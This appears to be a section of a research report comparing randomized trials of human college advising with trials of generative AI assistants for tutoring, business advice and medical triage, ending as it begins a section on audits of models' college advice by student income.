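Bottom Line is a nonprofit that advises low-income students in several US cities. High school juniors who apply qualify if they have a grade average of at least 2.5 and a family income below twice the federal poverty line. For the high school classes of 2015 and 2016, it did not have room for everyone who qualified, so it held a lottery. Barr and Castleman (2025), in *Increasing Degree Attainment Among Low-Income Students*, followed the 2,422 students who entered the lottery. Castleman also worked on the first texting trials and on the national campaigns that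 did not repeat those trials' gains.

Students who won a place met an advisor for about an hour every three or four weeks during their senior year, usually at Bottom Line's office. Together they drew up a list of colleges, completed the applications and the FAFSA, compared the financial aid offers and chose where to go. The advisors were full-time, salaried college graduates with 50 to 60 students each. On average, a student got 10 to 15 hours of an advisor's time, while a typical public high school counselor could spend about an hour and a half per student on college admission.

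Some students kept an advisor in college. Bottom Line has staff at a set of target colleges, mostly moderately selective four-year ones, and about 43 percent of the students offered advising enrolled at one of them. Those students could meet an advisor three or four times a semester in their first year and about twice a semester in later years, for up to six years after high school.

Students in the control group got nothing from Bottom Line, but some had other help. Of all the students in the trial, 44 percent were already working with another college access program when they applied. The trial therefore measured what intensive advising adds in cities where many students already have some advising.

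| Outcome | Control group | Difference with advising (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in any college | about 82% | +5.3 |
| Enrolled in a four-year college | about 70% | +9.1 |
| Bachelor's degree within four years | 26.8% | +6.2 |
| Bachelor's degree within five years | 47.1% | +7.6 |
| Bachelor's degree within six years (class of 2015 only) | 52.8% | +9.6 |

The five-year gain is one more graduate for every 13 students offered an advisor. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about 4 points, so even the low end would exceed any effect that chatbot trials have found on staying in college. The gain was nearly the same in the Boston area (7.4 points) and in New York (7.2 points), and Barr and Castleman could not detect differences between individual advisors, so the result does not seem to depend on a few gifted people.

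The result depends on who applied. Nationally, only about 10 percent of people who grow up in low-income families have a bachelor's degree by 25, according to the American Economic Association's *Navigating the college choice process* (2025), a summary of the study. In the control group, nearly half had one within five years of high school. These students had decent grades and had completed an application to get help. The trial provides no evidence about students with a grade average below 2.5, and little about those who would never have applied.

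### College choice or continued support?

Bottom Line's lottery was for the whole program, so the trial can't directly separate the effects of senior-year advising from those of support in college. Barr and Castleman used indirect evidence to argue that most of the gain came from where students enrolled.

Before the lottery, every applicant listed the colleges that interested them. More than 40 percent named at least one with a low graduation rate and a high price, even after financial aid. Nearly two-thirds named one whose graduation rate was low for a student with their grades and test scores. The students with the least promising lists gained the most from advising. For students whose lists were one standard deviation worse than average, the effect on degrees was 3 to 4 points larger.

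The researchers then used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that predicts from each student's background how much a program changes an outcome for that student. The students whose choice of college was likely to improve most were generally also those whose chance of a degree was likely to rise most. From this pattern, they estimated that each additional point in the graduation rate of a student's first college raised the student's chance of graduating by 0.93 points. Advising appears to have moved students to colleges with graduation rates about 6 points higher on average, which would account for about 5.5 of the 7.6 points, or 72 percent.

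By the same method, the support in college accounts for 0.6 points, or about 8 percent of the total. That figure is the product of two effects. Advising raised enrollment at the target colleges by 10 points, and attending one raised a student's chance of a degree by an estimated 6.2 points beyond what the college's graduation rate would predict. The 6.2-point estimate was not statistically significant.

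These shares are less certain than the overall effect because estimating them requires assuming that none of the other things advising changed, such as a student's confidence, varied with the quality of the college. Barr and Castleman acknowledge that this assumption may be wrong. A firmer answer would require a second lottery, held after students enrolled, for the support in college alone.

If the college-choice explanation is right, the advisors helped mainly with choosing a college, rather than with the paperwork that most chatbots help with. In a survey of the first class, 97 percent of students had filed the FAFSA, with no significant difference between the two groups. Advised students had applied to nearly three more colleges, and 84 percent had gone over their aid offers with someone, compared with 67 percent of the control group. Only 56 percent of students answered the survey, so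 these figures are suggestive. Still, a chatbot that helped students file every form on time would probably have reproduced little of Bottom Line's gain.

Advising cost $4,161 per student offered it, or about $55,000 per additional degree based on the five-year effect. Barr and Castleman prefer to count only the $2,145 spent before college, which lowers the cost per additional degree to about $28,000 but assumes that the support in college added nothing. Either way, they found no other rigorously tested program, including financial aid, that produced more degrees per dollar. They estimate that advising every eligible US high school student would cost $2.7 billion.

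A program of that size might achieve less per student because better colleges have limited room. Barr and Castleman expect these colleges to expand, since a 10 percent rise in applications has been associated with a 4.4 percent rise in enrollment. But enrollment would then grow less than half as fast as applications, so some advised students might take places that would otherwise have gone to other students.

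### Advisors students never meet

Remote advising is cheaper because one person can serve students across the country. The College Board and the College Advising Corps, a nonprofit, tested it on 16,256 students in the class of 2018 who came from low- and middle-income families and had scored in the top 10 percent on the SAT or PSAT. Three-quarters of them were offered an advisor by video, phone, email and text, and the rest were not (Gurantz, Pender and colleagues, 2020, *Virtual Advising for High-Achieving High School Students*).

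The advisors reached out to students repeatedly by letter, email, text and phone, but only 44 percent took up the offer. Even so, each of the 23 advisors had about 235 students, four times a Bottom Line caseload. The students who responded were already somewhat more likely to attend a college with a high graduation rate, so the advising tended not to reach those with more to gain.

The offer of an advisor did not change the share of students who went to college, which was 87 percent in the control group. It raised the share who enrolled at colleges where more than 70 percent of students graduate by 2.7 points, from about 50 percent. The average graduation rate of the colleges students attended rose by 0.8 points, compared with an implied rise of about 6 points for Bottom Line. The low-income students offered an advisor also got four extra free SAT score reports, which may have contributed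 to these gains, although free reports had not changed enrollment in the College Board's brochure campaign.

These students were not typical of those who lack guidance, since 40 percent had a parent with a bachelor's degree. A trial in California came closer. Phillips and Reber (2019), in *Does Virtual Advising Increase College Enrollment?*, recruited more than 6,500 juniors at high schools that mainly served low-income Hispanic and Black students. About 60 percent had parents who had never attended college. The design is unusually useful because it tested automation both with and without a person:

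- The control group got whatever help its schools and other programs offered.
- The automated version added a website, weekly emails and texts, and $20 gift cards for steps such as taking the SAT. It cost $84 per student.
- The advisor version added a personal advisor who worked by text, email, phone and social media. It cost $529.

Over 15 months, students with an advisor exchanged about 11 texts or emails with that person and spoke by phone about twice. They had more contact than students who were offered advising in the FAFSA campaigns, but far less than Bottom Line's 10 hours.

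Both versions made students feel better informed. The advisor version raised students' sense of support by 0.15 standard deviations and the automated one by 0.08. The automated version's effect on support is surprising because the questions were about whether students had *someone* who would help them. Phillips and Reber suggest that students saw the automated messages as coming from people who meant to be supportive.

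The advisor also seems to have changed where students applied. Applications to the University of California, the more selective of the state's two public four-year systems, rose by 4.4 points with an advisor. Applications to more than one type of four-year college rose by about 5 points, and this was the only rewarded step on which either version had a clear effect. But neither version raised enrollment at four-year colleges. The confidence intervals rule out gains of more than 2.7 points for the automated version and 3.2 points for the advisor. Phillips had co-founded the nonprofit that ran the program, so skepticism among the evaluators is unlikely to explain the result.

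First-generation students did not consistently gain more than others, though the advisor's effect on their applications was somewhat larger. The advisor also seemed to matter more for students who had said beforehand that their parents would not help with applications. For students who described themselves as disorganized, the automated version worked about as well as the advisor. Software could plausibly handle reminders while an advisor gives the help a parent would, but most of these group differences were not statistically significant.

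Phillips and Reber offer two explanations for the lack of an effect on enrollment. To join, students had to fill in an application, get a parent's signature and return it by a deadline, which may have screened out those who most needed reminders. The students who joined may also have had little room to improve, since 79 percent of the control group filed the FAFSA on time. But only about half of that group went to a four-year college, and many of the others had good enough grades to attend one, so enrollment could still have risen.

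Their other explanation is that remote help is weaker than help in person. They point to an earlier version of the program in Los Angeles, in which advisors close to the students' age met them face to face. It cost about $1,000 per student and raised four-year enrollment by an estimated 3.5 points. That estimate was significant only at the 10 percent level, so the true effect could have been close to zero, and the two versions may have been equally effective.

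### Twenty-four students with a coach

*Student Coaching* (Oreopoulos and Petronijevic, 2018) compared text messages with personal coaches among students in first-year economics at the University of Toronto in fall 2015. The control group of 1,820 students took a personality test, while the other groups did an online exercise about their goals. In those other groups, 2,024 students were also offered messages with study advice and encouragement at least weekly. All students could use the university's ordinary services.

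The texting program was partly automated, but students could write back about anything, and staff usually answered within an hour. About a quarter of students wrote back by text, some of them about family pressure or a bad exam. Yet the program had no effect on grades. The estimate was −0.1 points out of 100, and the confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 0.7 points.

Coaching had a larger estimated effect, but the estimate is uncertain because the coached group was small. Coached students' grades rose by 4.9 points, from an average of 69. The university assigned only 24 students to coaching, of whom 17 accepted, and the coaches were four older undergraduates. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 9 points, and standard methods tend to understate the uncertainty when one group is this small. When the researchers measured grades relative to the class average, the gain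 was no longer significant. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Student coaching* (2021) gives the trial its top rating for random assignment and low dropout, which does not show that the sample was large enough.

Each coach had four or five students, so they could remember what every student was struggling with and get in touch to ask about it. They joked with students and asked open questions until the students felt able to describe the real problem. About half of the regular meetings took place by Skype or text, so being in the same room can't fully explain the coaches' results. In the texting program, a student had to raise a problem first. J-PAL points out that nobody there contacted individual students to ask how they were doing.

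The researchers next tried to combine the coaches' approach with the low cost of texting. *Improving Nonacademic Student Outcomes Using Online and Text-Message Coaching*, by Oreopoulos, Petronijevic and colleagues, reports a trial with over 3,000 students. It found benefits for outcomes other than grades, but no effect on grades or credits. Inside Higher Ed reported that the team had tested online exercises, study plans and reminders on thousands of students over four years, and that these had generally not improved academic performance in a meaningful way. This is strong evidence that the university's low-cost programs did not raise grades, though the evidence that its coaches raised them is weak.

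### More advisors for students already in college

The best evidence that human advisors do not always help comes from a much larger trial. MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success) is a three-year program developed by Georgia State, the university that introduced the Pounce chatbot. It gives students a dedicated advisor who helps them choose courses, draws up a plan for graduating on time, and receives an alert when a student goes off track. Eleven universities tested it with 10,946 students who were low-income or first-generation. Four in five were eligible for Pell Grants, and just over half were first-generation.

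Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that supported the trial, reports that after four years MAAPS had no effect on earning a degree or staying in college. After six years, 70 percent of each group had a degree. Including those still enrolled, the figures were 76 percent with MAAPS and 77 percent without. If the two groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for the difference in degree rates is under 2 points. Even allowing for rounding in the published rates, an average gain of 3 points is unlikely, and one as large as Bottom Line's is very unlikely.

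The control group had its university's usual services, which would normally include academic advisors, so the trial compared extra advising with ordinary advising. A second advisor may add little because the first already provides the essential help. The result therefore does not show that colleges could remove their advisors without harm.

The MAAPS result also fits the explanation that Bottom Line worked by changing which college students chose. MAAPS students had already enrolled, so their advisors could not steer them to a college with a higher graduation rate. Barr and Castleman attributed little of Bottom Line's effect to its support during college, the part most like MAAPS. Other explanations are possible. For example, busy advisors at some of the 11 universities may have spent less time with students than the program intended.

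### Four hours in a small group

If human advisors are valuable because they help students make a decision, they might not need 10 hours to do it. *Brief yet Effective* (Barrios-Fernández, Eluchans-Errázuriz and Ramírez-Espinoza, 2026) tested a much shorter program in 229 vocational high schools in Chile. Fewer than half of Chilean high schools employ a counselor, so many students in the control group probably had little professional guidance.

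Some schools received an information package for every senior. It showed deadlines, typical earnings and the fact that many students could attend college for free, and it cost $2.27 per student. At other schools, four randomly chosen students in each class also met with a trained counselor for four one-hour sessions between August and November 2021. They discussed their plans, compared programs on a government website, went through the financial aid form and learned how to apply. The sessions covered the same facts as the package and brought the total cost to about $98 per student.

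The package alone had no detectable effect on enrollment. Among the 814 students offered the sessions, enrollment in higher education within three years rose by 7 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 11. The control group's rate was 53 or 59 percent, because the paper's figures conflict. Two-thirds of the gain was in technical programs and one-third in bachelor's degrees. The gain also lasted, since the share of students who enrolled right after high school and two years later had graduated or were still studying rose by 4.7 points.

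A survey at the end of the school year suggests why the sessions worked when the package did not. Students who had only the package knew slightly more but were no more confident in what they knew. With the sessions, the share of students who felt they understood financial aid well rose by 21 points, from 47 percent. Only about a third of students responded, and those offered counseling were more likely to, so the exact size of this difference is uncertain.

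Enrollment rose by 11 points among students whose mothers had not finished high school and by 3 points among the rest, as one would expect if a counselor stands in for a parent who knows the system. But by a rough calculation, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The same was true of the course chatbot's result for first-generation students.

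The sessions also failed to reach many of the intended students. About 60 percent of those selected came to at least one, and only 22 percent came to all four. The gain was concentrated among students who attended school at least 95 percent of the time, with no significant effect among the others. Because the sessions were held during the school day, students did not have to apply or go to an office, but those absent from school still missed them.

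Advice may also have an unusually large effect in Chile, because about 70 percent of students in its vocational schools qualify for free higher education. A student who learns this and fills in the form removes much of the cost. Price may have stopped the low-income students in the Texas texting trial who applied but did not enroll.

### Comparing the programs

| Program | Contact with a person | Relationship | Main result | Cost per student |
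|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom Line | 10 to 15 hours before college, more for some later | One advisor, mostly in person | +7.6 points in bachelor's degrees after five years | $2,145 before college, $4,161 in all |
| College Board's remote advising | Video, phone and messages, for the 44% who responded | One remote advisor for about 235 students | No change in overall enrollment, +2.7 points at colleges with high graduation rates | – |
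| California, automated | None | None | No detectable effect on four-year enrollment | $84 |
| California, with advisor | About 11 exchanges of messages and two calls | One remote advisor | No detectable effect on four-year enrollment | $529 |
| Toronto texts | Staff replies to students who wrote | No assigned person | No effect on grades | – |
| Toronto coaches | Regular meetings over a school year | One older student for four or five others | +4.9 points in grades, but only 24 students | – |
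| MAAPS | Three years of additional advising | One advisor on campus | No effect on degrees after six years | – |
| Chile | Up to four hours | One counselor for a group of four | +7 points in enrollment | $98 |

More hours and a closer relationship don't always go with better results in the table, as Chile and MAAPS show, and the rows measure different things. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues describe the gains in Chile as comparable to those of much more intensive programs such as Bottom Line. That is true for enrollment in any college, but Chile's extra students mostly entered short technical programs, and over 80 percent of Bottom Line's control group was going to college anyway. A US school can't expect $98 of group counseling to achieve what Bottom Line did for $4,161.

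Comparisons within a single trial are more reliable than comparisons between trials, because students were randomly assigned to a person or a cheaper substitute. In Chile, a conversation raised enrollment, while the same information on paper did not. In California, a remote advisor broadened applications but had no detectable effect on enrollment, whether or not the comparison was with automation. In Toronto, coaches did better than text messages, but the evidence is very thin. No trial randomly assigned similar students to the same advisor either in person or remotely, so the value of meeting face to face is still unknown.

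The likely loss from removing a human advisor therefore depends on what that advisor does. A high school that replaced someone who spends 10 hours helping each student decide where to apply would risk losing a large gain. A university that ended additional advising like MAAPS might see no change in its graduation rate. Most counselors and college advisors fall somewhere between these two cases. None of these trials took away the help that students ordinarily get.

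Castleman told the American Economic Association that "human-centric approaches may generate substantially larger effects" than "AI-first interventions." His trial shows that human advising can work, but it had no AI group, and its advisors worked before generative AI assistants existed. The automated programs in these trials sent prepared messages and could not discuss a student's list of colleges. An AI assistant that can discuss the list might provide some of the gain from human advising or none of it, and finding out would require a trial that compares it directly with a human advisor.

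## Trials of generative AI assistants in courses, business and health

Few trials have measured the outcomes of generative AI assistants that advise students about college. The closest evidence comes from trials of assistants for other tasks, such as tutoring university students, advising small businesses in Kenya, and helping the public judge medical symptoms. People using these assistants, like students using a college advisor, have to notice a problem, describe it, and decide what to do with the answer. Most of these trials tested models from 2023 to 2025, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The much stronger models released since then give better answers, but only to the questions people ask.

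### The University of Maryland's study assistant

The University of Maryland's provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked researchers to test a new AI study assistant before giving it to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay's *Same researcher, opposite results* (2026). Liu, Sweet and colleagues describe the trial in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. It took place in fall 2025 with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. The researchers grouped instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose which of them would get the assistant. Fifteen instructors got it, and the other 15 taught as usual.

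The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. When a student asked a question, the software searched the course materials the instructor had selected and passed the relevant parts to the model, which used them to write an answer. Students in the comparison classes had their ordinary instructors and course websites. Everyone could also use ChatGPT and other private tools, so the trial measured the effect of adding an official assistant when students already have AI.

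The results were bad for the assistant. The table shows them in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sections of the same course | All courses |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade | −0.37 | −0.29 (significant only at the 10% level) |
| Views of course pages | −0.37 | Similar |
| Days active on the course website | −0.51 | Similar |
| Recorded participation | −0.90 | Similar |

A loss of 0.37 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Some of the drop in page views may be harmless, because a student can ask the assistant when an essay is due instead of looking it up. The drop in participation is more worrying, because participation covers discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments.

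### What 30 instructors can show

The trial included thousands of students but randomly assigned the assistant among only 30 instructors. Students in a class share an instructor, exams and a grading standard, so their grades are not independent. If the assistant group happened to include a few strict graders, its grades would be lower for reasons unrelated to AI.

Researchers measure this loss of information with the design effect:

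design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of students per instructor, about 79 at Maryland, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in grades that lies between classes rather than within them. If *ρ* were 0.1, the design effect would be 8.8. The 2,379 students would then provide as much information as about 270 students randomized individually, and the margin of error would be 0.24 standard deviations instead of 0.08.

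Comparing instructors of the same course should reduce the problem, because their exams and students are more alike, but it also leaves out instructors who had no such match. The estimate for all courses is −0.29, with a 95 percent confidence interval that includes zero. The assistant therefore probably did not raise grades by much, but the size of any loss is very uncertain.

The university's technology staff give larger numbers for the study. Clark, Engelberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI, AI Everywhere, and Not a Chance to Think*, describe more than 40 instructors and 3,000 students. The extra instructors may never have been part of the randomized sample, but if they left after randomization, the two groups might no longer have been comparable.

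### A large effect from a tool few students used

Only about 15 percent of the students with access to the assistant used it, and about 40 percent of those users had just one session. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) argues that such large losses are hard to believe when so few students used the tool.

A calculation supports this objection. If the assistant had lowered grades only among its users, their grades would have had to fall by 0.29 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.9 standard deviations, to produce the average loss. One or two sessions with a study assistant are very unlikely to cause a drop that large, which would move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 3 percent.

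If the loss is real, most of it must therefore have fallen on students who never opened the assistant. L O L G O P (2026), a pseudonymous critic of AI in schools, reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class* that grades did fall among nonusers and suggests that the assistant's presence made AI seem more expected or permissible. Students might then have relied more on ChatGPT. Instructors might also have changed their courses, for example by setting fewer online quizzes, which would lower recorded participation for a whole class. Either way, the harm would have come from people's reactions to the assistant, not from its answers. Chance could also have produced part of the loss because there were so few instructors.

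The assistant gave direct answers unless an instructor switched it to a tutoring mode that guided students toward the answer. Only two instructors had that mode on at the end of the term. About 74 percent of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, 11 percent were for practice or test preparation, and fewer than 1 percent were for feedback on the student's own work. The trial therefore provides little evidence about an assistant that makes students do the reasoning.

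*Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* (Palmer, 2026) quotes Rice as saying, "We don't have clear findings from the study." The university has put the wider release on hold.

### First-generation students at Maryland

The estimated loss in final grades among first-generation students was more than twice the loss among other students. This is contrary to the common expectation that first-generation students would gain most, but the estimate is also uncertain.

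If a fifth of the students were first-generation and lost twice as much as the rest, an average loss of 0.29 standard deviations would mean a loss of about 0.48 for them and 0.24 for the others. By a rough calculation, that 0.24 gap would have a margin of error of at least 0.2. Comparing students within a class removes one source of error, since a strict grader is strict with everyone. But Liu and colleagues looked at several characteristics and found little evidence of other differences in the assistant's effects. One large gap among several comparisons could be due to chance, as the early claim about Georgia State's reminder chatbot seems to have been.

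It is also unclear how the assistant would have hurt first-generation students more. If most of them never used it, the explanation must involve something else that changed in the class. For instance, a student with no one at home to ask might depend more on quizzes and discussions, and so lose more if those became less important. The trial doesn't establish this, but a college could check by tracking course participation separately for first-generation students and their classmates.

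### Instructors who built their own assistants

A larger trial found the opposite effect on learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied science, technology and mathematics. Some instructors built tutors that asked students questions before giving answers. Others created practice exams, or simulated clients that students had to interview.

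All the instructors submitted a plan and received technical support. Li and colleagues then chose at random which classes would introduce the tools immediately and which would wait at least one term. To allow for differences between instructors, they compared each class's exam scores with scores from the same instructor's earlier classes. They used only supervised exams on which students could not get help from AI. Differences in grading are more likely to affect Maryland's comparison, which used final grades.

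Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students (95 percent confidence interval, 0.06 to 0.59) and by 0.26 in the analysis of class averages (0.02 to 0.51). The researchers detected no change in engagement or course ratings.

This estimate of learning gains comes from 44 classes, counting each term separately, so the gain could be close to zero or very large. The researchers excluded ten other classes because students could have used AI on the exams. This rule is sensible, but they had not set it in advance. The main analysis also leaves out two classes that were assigned the tools but did not properly introduce them. In one, the instructor found the AI's answers too inaccurate and had no time to fix them. Including both classes gave similar results, but a college should expect some of its instructors to have the same problem.

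Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between Maryland's −0.29 and the later trial's +0.32, which by a rough calculation is about three times its standard error. Li and colleagues attribute their success to instructors' control over the design. That is plausible, but Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they chose the materials and could change the mode. The trials also differed in subject, type of exam, and how much support instructors received. *Interact More, Learn More?*, a trial of an AI tutor that drew on materials from an introductory marketing course, found no significant effect on performance.

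Nearly half of the 55 classes were for graduate students, and the universities included Yale, Cornell and Northwestern. The trial is good evidence that a carefully designed assistant can raise exam scores, but weak evidence about how well one would work at a community college with few staff to build it.

### Encouragement and guidance in Chile

Most of the Maryland students who were given an assistant had to work out how to use it themselves. In *Guidance Over Adoption*, Gallegos (2026) tested whether advice on using one makes a difference. Gallegos built an assistant in ChatGPT for an econometrics course at a selective Chilean university, using ten semesters of lecture notes, exams and solutions. Everyone in the course could open it through a link on the course website, so neither of the two experiments compared students with an assistant to students without one.

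Before the midterm, a third of students received three messages encouraging them to try the assistant, and the rest received none. Before the final, Gallegos randomized students again, and about half received three emails on how to study with it. The emails included prompts for generating practice questions and getting feedback, recommended working through problems step by step, and told students to check the answers.

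| | Encouragement before the midterm | Guidance before the final |
|---|---|---|
| Students analyzed | 303 | 289 |
| Used the assistant, comparison group | 51% | 49% |
| Change in use | +11 points | +11 points |
| Change in exam grade (standard deviations) | +0.05 (−0.17 to 0.28) | +0.22 (0.02 to 0.41) |
| Change in share passing the exam | – | +12.8 points, from 65% |

Guidance raised scores on open-ended questions, which require students to show their reasoning, but had no detectable effect on multiple-choice questions. Students who received guidance were more likely to report using the assistant as a tutor. This suggests that how students used the assistant mattered more than whether they used it.

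However, the comparison between encouragement and guidance is less clear than the title implies. The two effects differ by about 0.17 standard deviations, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so chance could explain the gap. The final exam also mattered more than the midterm, because students had to pass the course to continue to the master's stage of their degree. Gallegos acknowledges that the emails may have changed how students studied overall. For example, a student told to practice with worked problems could do better without getting better answers from the assistant.

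The guidance cost little, and a college could easily send similar messages to students who use an AI advisor. But three-quarters of the students in Chile had attended private high schools, and 95 percent of the comparison group for the final exam already used some AI tool to study. Students who are less familiar with AI might gain more from guidance, or they might need someone to show them in person how to use it.

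### What students stopped doing

If an AI assistant displaces other help, its benefit will be smaller than the quality of its answers suggests. At Maryland, students who used the assistant were more likely than nonusers in the same classes to report asking instructors fewer course questions and sending them fewer messages, though self-selection could explain this. The drop in participation on the course website is stronger evidence of displacement because it comes from the randomized comparison, but that comparison is still uncertain.

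*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, an October 2026 working paper, says that an AI tutor "may displace engagement with existing learning activities." A version for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference says that it "may reduce" engagement. The second wording is safer because students can take part less without replacing that activity with anything, and few of these students used the assistant.

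In the 19-university trial, about a quarter of the 25 instructors who used AI said that students' use of human help had changed. One reported that "fewer students email me about course logistics or come to my office hours." Students saw advantages, and one was glad not to need office hours for every tiny question. For an instructor with 200 students, fewer emails about deadlines may leave more time for difficult problems. But a student who emails about a deadline may also mention having lost a job. The instructor won't hear about it if the student asks an AI instead, and a count of emails can't distinguish that loss from a drop in routine questions.

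Other trials found less displacement. In Chile, students who received guidance rated the course readings as less useful than the comparison group did. They did not rate the lectures lower, and their lower rating of teaching assistants' sessions could be due to chance. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment with 334 university students preparing for an exam that paid them for good results. Some received only a textbook, while others also got an AI tutor based on GPT-4. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations without reducing students' reading effort. But this was a laboratory experiment with a fixed task, so students had less opportunity to skip other work than they would over a semester.

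### Students who never ask

Low use is a larger problem for an assistant on a website than for a text reminder, because students have to start the conversation themselves. At Maryland, students with the lowest high school grades were generally more likely to use the tool than those with higher grades, and Hispanic students were more likely to use it than white students. The assistant attracted some students who might need extra help, but the great majority never opened it.

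Getting people to try an assistant also does not ensure that they use it regularly. *One Click Away* reports a two-year school experiment with Khanmigo, the AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy. Although 96 percent of students tried it at least once, the typical student wrote to it on about one practice day in three, and in only 17 percent of sessions that included a mistake. Many of the messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. Mathematics scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about the same as with Khan Academy practice without AI.

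Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, found that nearly half of children who had an AI learning platform but no human tutor never used it, and that human tutors increased use. But SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, an overview from a Stanford research program, concludes that human oversight has improved engagement but not achievement. A college that adds staff to encourage students to use an AI advisor should therefore measure whether students complete their applications or stay enrolled, as well as how often they log in.

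### A business advisor in Kenya

Students in the course trials could check an answer against a textbook, but business advice is harder to check because its value depends on the business. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2023, since revised), Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested an AI advisor with 640 small business owners in Kenya. Over five months, owners in the treatment group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice through WhatsApp. The control group received a standard business guide, so the trial compared AI with written information rather than with a human mentor.

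On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on business performance. But the effect was 0.27 standard deviations larger for owners whose businesses were doing well at the start than for those whose businesses were doing poorly. In the revised paper, the stronger businesses did about 15 percent better with the assistant, and the weaker ones about 8 percent worse. The estimated loss for weaker businesses is less certain than the difference between the groups. Because the trial tested that difference directly, it is better evidence of unequal effects than most of the findings about first-generation students, although it is only one trial.

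In the first version, the researchers suggested that struggling owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. For the revision, they analyzed the conversations further and found no clear difference in what the two groups asked or in the advice they received. The difference in results seemed to come from which suggestions owners chose and how they carried them out.

For example, an assistant might suggest that a shop owner cut prices, advertise, or look for a cheaper supplier. An owner who knows that the shop barely makes money on each sale will ignore the suggestion to cut prices, while one who is desperate for customers may try it immediately. Every suggestion would be reasonable for some shop, so checking the assistant's answers for errors would not reveal that an owner had followed one that was wrong for theirs.

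Something similar could happen with college advice. A student who understands financial aid can see that a suggestion to apply to more expensive colleges makes sense only if those colleges offer enough aid. Another student might follow the same suggestion and be left with acceptances the family can't afford. That risk depends partly on whether someone goes over the list with the student. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may tailor their suggestions better, but they still need enough information about the person's situation.

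### Medical scenarios

A trial of medical advice shows in more detail where good information gets lost. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), gave medical scenarios written by doctors to 1,298 people in the UK. Participants had to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

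| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | No better or worse than with a model |

People using a model were less likely to identify a relevant condition than people who looked for information in their usual way. The models contained enough information to do much better, so the failure came from how people and models interacted.

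Information disappeared at two points. First, users often left out symptoms, especially in their first message, because they did not know which ones mattered. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70 percent of conversations, compared with 95 percent when they had the whole scenario. Second, users often failed to choose a relevant condition from the models' suggestions, which usually included more than one possibility, some of them wrong. More of the shortfall arose at the second point than at the first.

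The participants were not ill. Someone in real pain might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously, but someone frightened might do worse. The trial still shows why a model's test score cannot predict how well it will advise people. When the researchers had another language model play the patient, the results were better than with real people, so simulated users are not a safe substitute either. An audit that compares a model's college recommendations for complete student profiles has the same limitation, because a real student may not mention the facts that matter.

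Newer models could reduce both losses by asking more questions and stating more clearly which explanation is most likely. When a student writes that "my aid is wrong," a college advisor can likewise ask whether the student has received a verification request, a term the student may never have heard, and can check the record. An assistant connected to the college's records could check too, but one on the student's phone has only what the student types. Researchers would need to repeat the trial with people, not just give the models a harder exam, to find out whether newer models have solved the problem.

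### When weaker helpers gained more

AI does not always widen the gap between stronger and weaker users. In one trial, an AI system called Tutor CoPilot suggested responses human tutors could give when students made mistakes in mathematics. The trial, described in J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, included 783 tutors and 1,013 students at nine schools that received federal money to support low-income families. The comparison group had tutors without the AI, so every student in the trial had a human tutor.

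An early report by Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), found that students whose tutors had a GPT-4 assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. Among students of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. This is the reverse of the pattern in Kenya, perhaps because the studies were designed differently. The tutors got suggestions about a specific mistake and could change or reject them before the student saw them. The Kenyan owners had to define the problem themselves and bear the consequences of a bad choice.

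Another trial came closer to replacing the tutor. SCALE Initiative's *Research Notes* describes 165 students aged 13 to 15 who were randomly assigned, within each mathematics session, to chat with a human tutor, chat with Google's LearnLM model, or read prewritten hints. On later topics, students got 66 percent of problems right after help from LearnLM, 61 percent after a human tutor and 56 percent after hints. The trial was small and exploratory, so LearnLM's lead over human tutors is uncertain. Human tutors also reviewed LearnLM's messages and approved 76 percent with little or no editing, so students' results may have depended partly on the tutors' intervention in the rest.

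## How language models' college advice changes with a student's background

Students are using generative AI assistants to choose colleges, though no trial has shown whether the advice helps them. Researchers have audited the advice by checking whether a model's answers change when a student is described as poor. In two audits, low-income students got less ambitious suggestions. In the larger audit, the gaps were widest when the model was given little other information about the student.

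### Who asks AI about college

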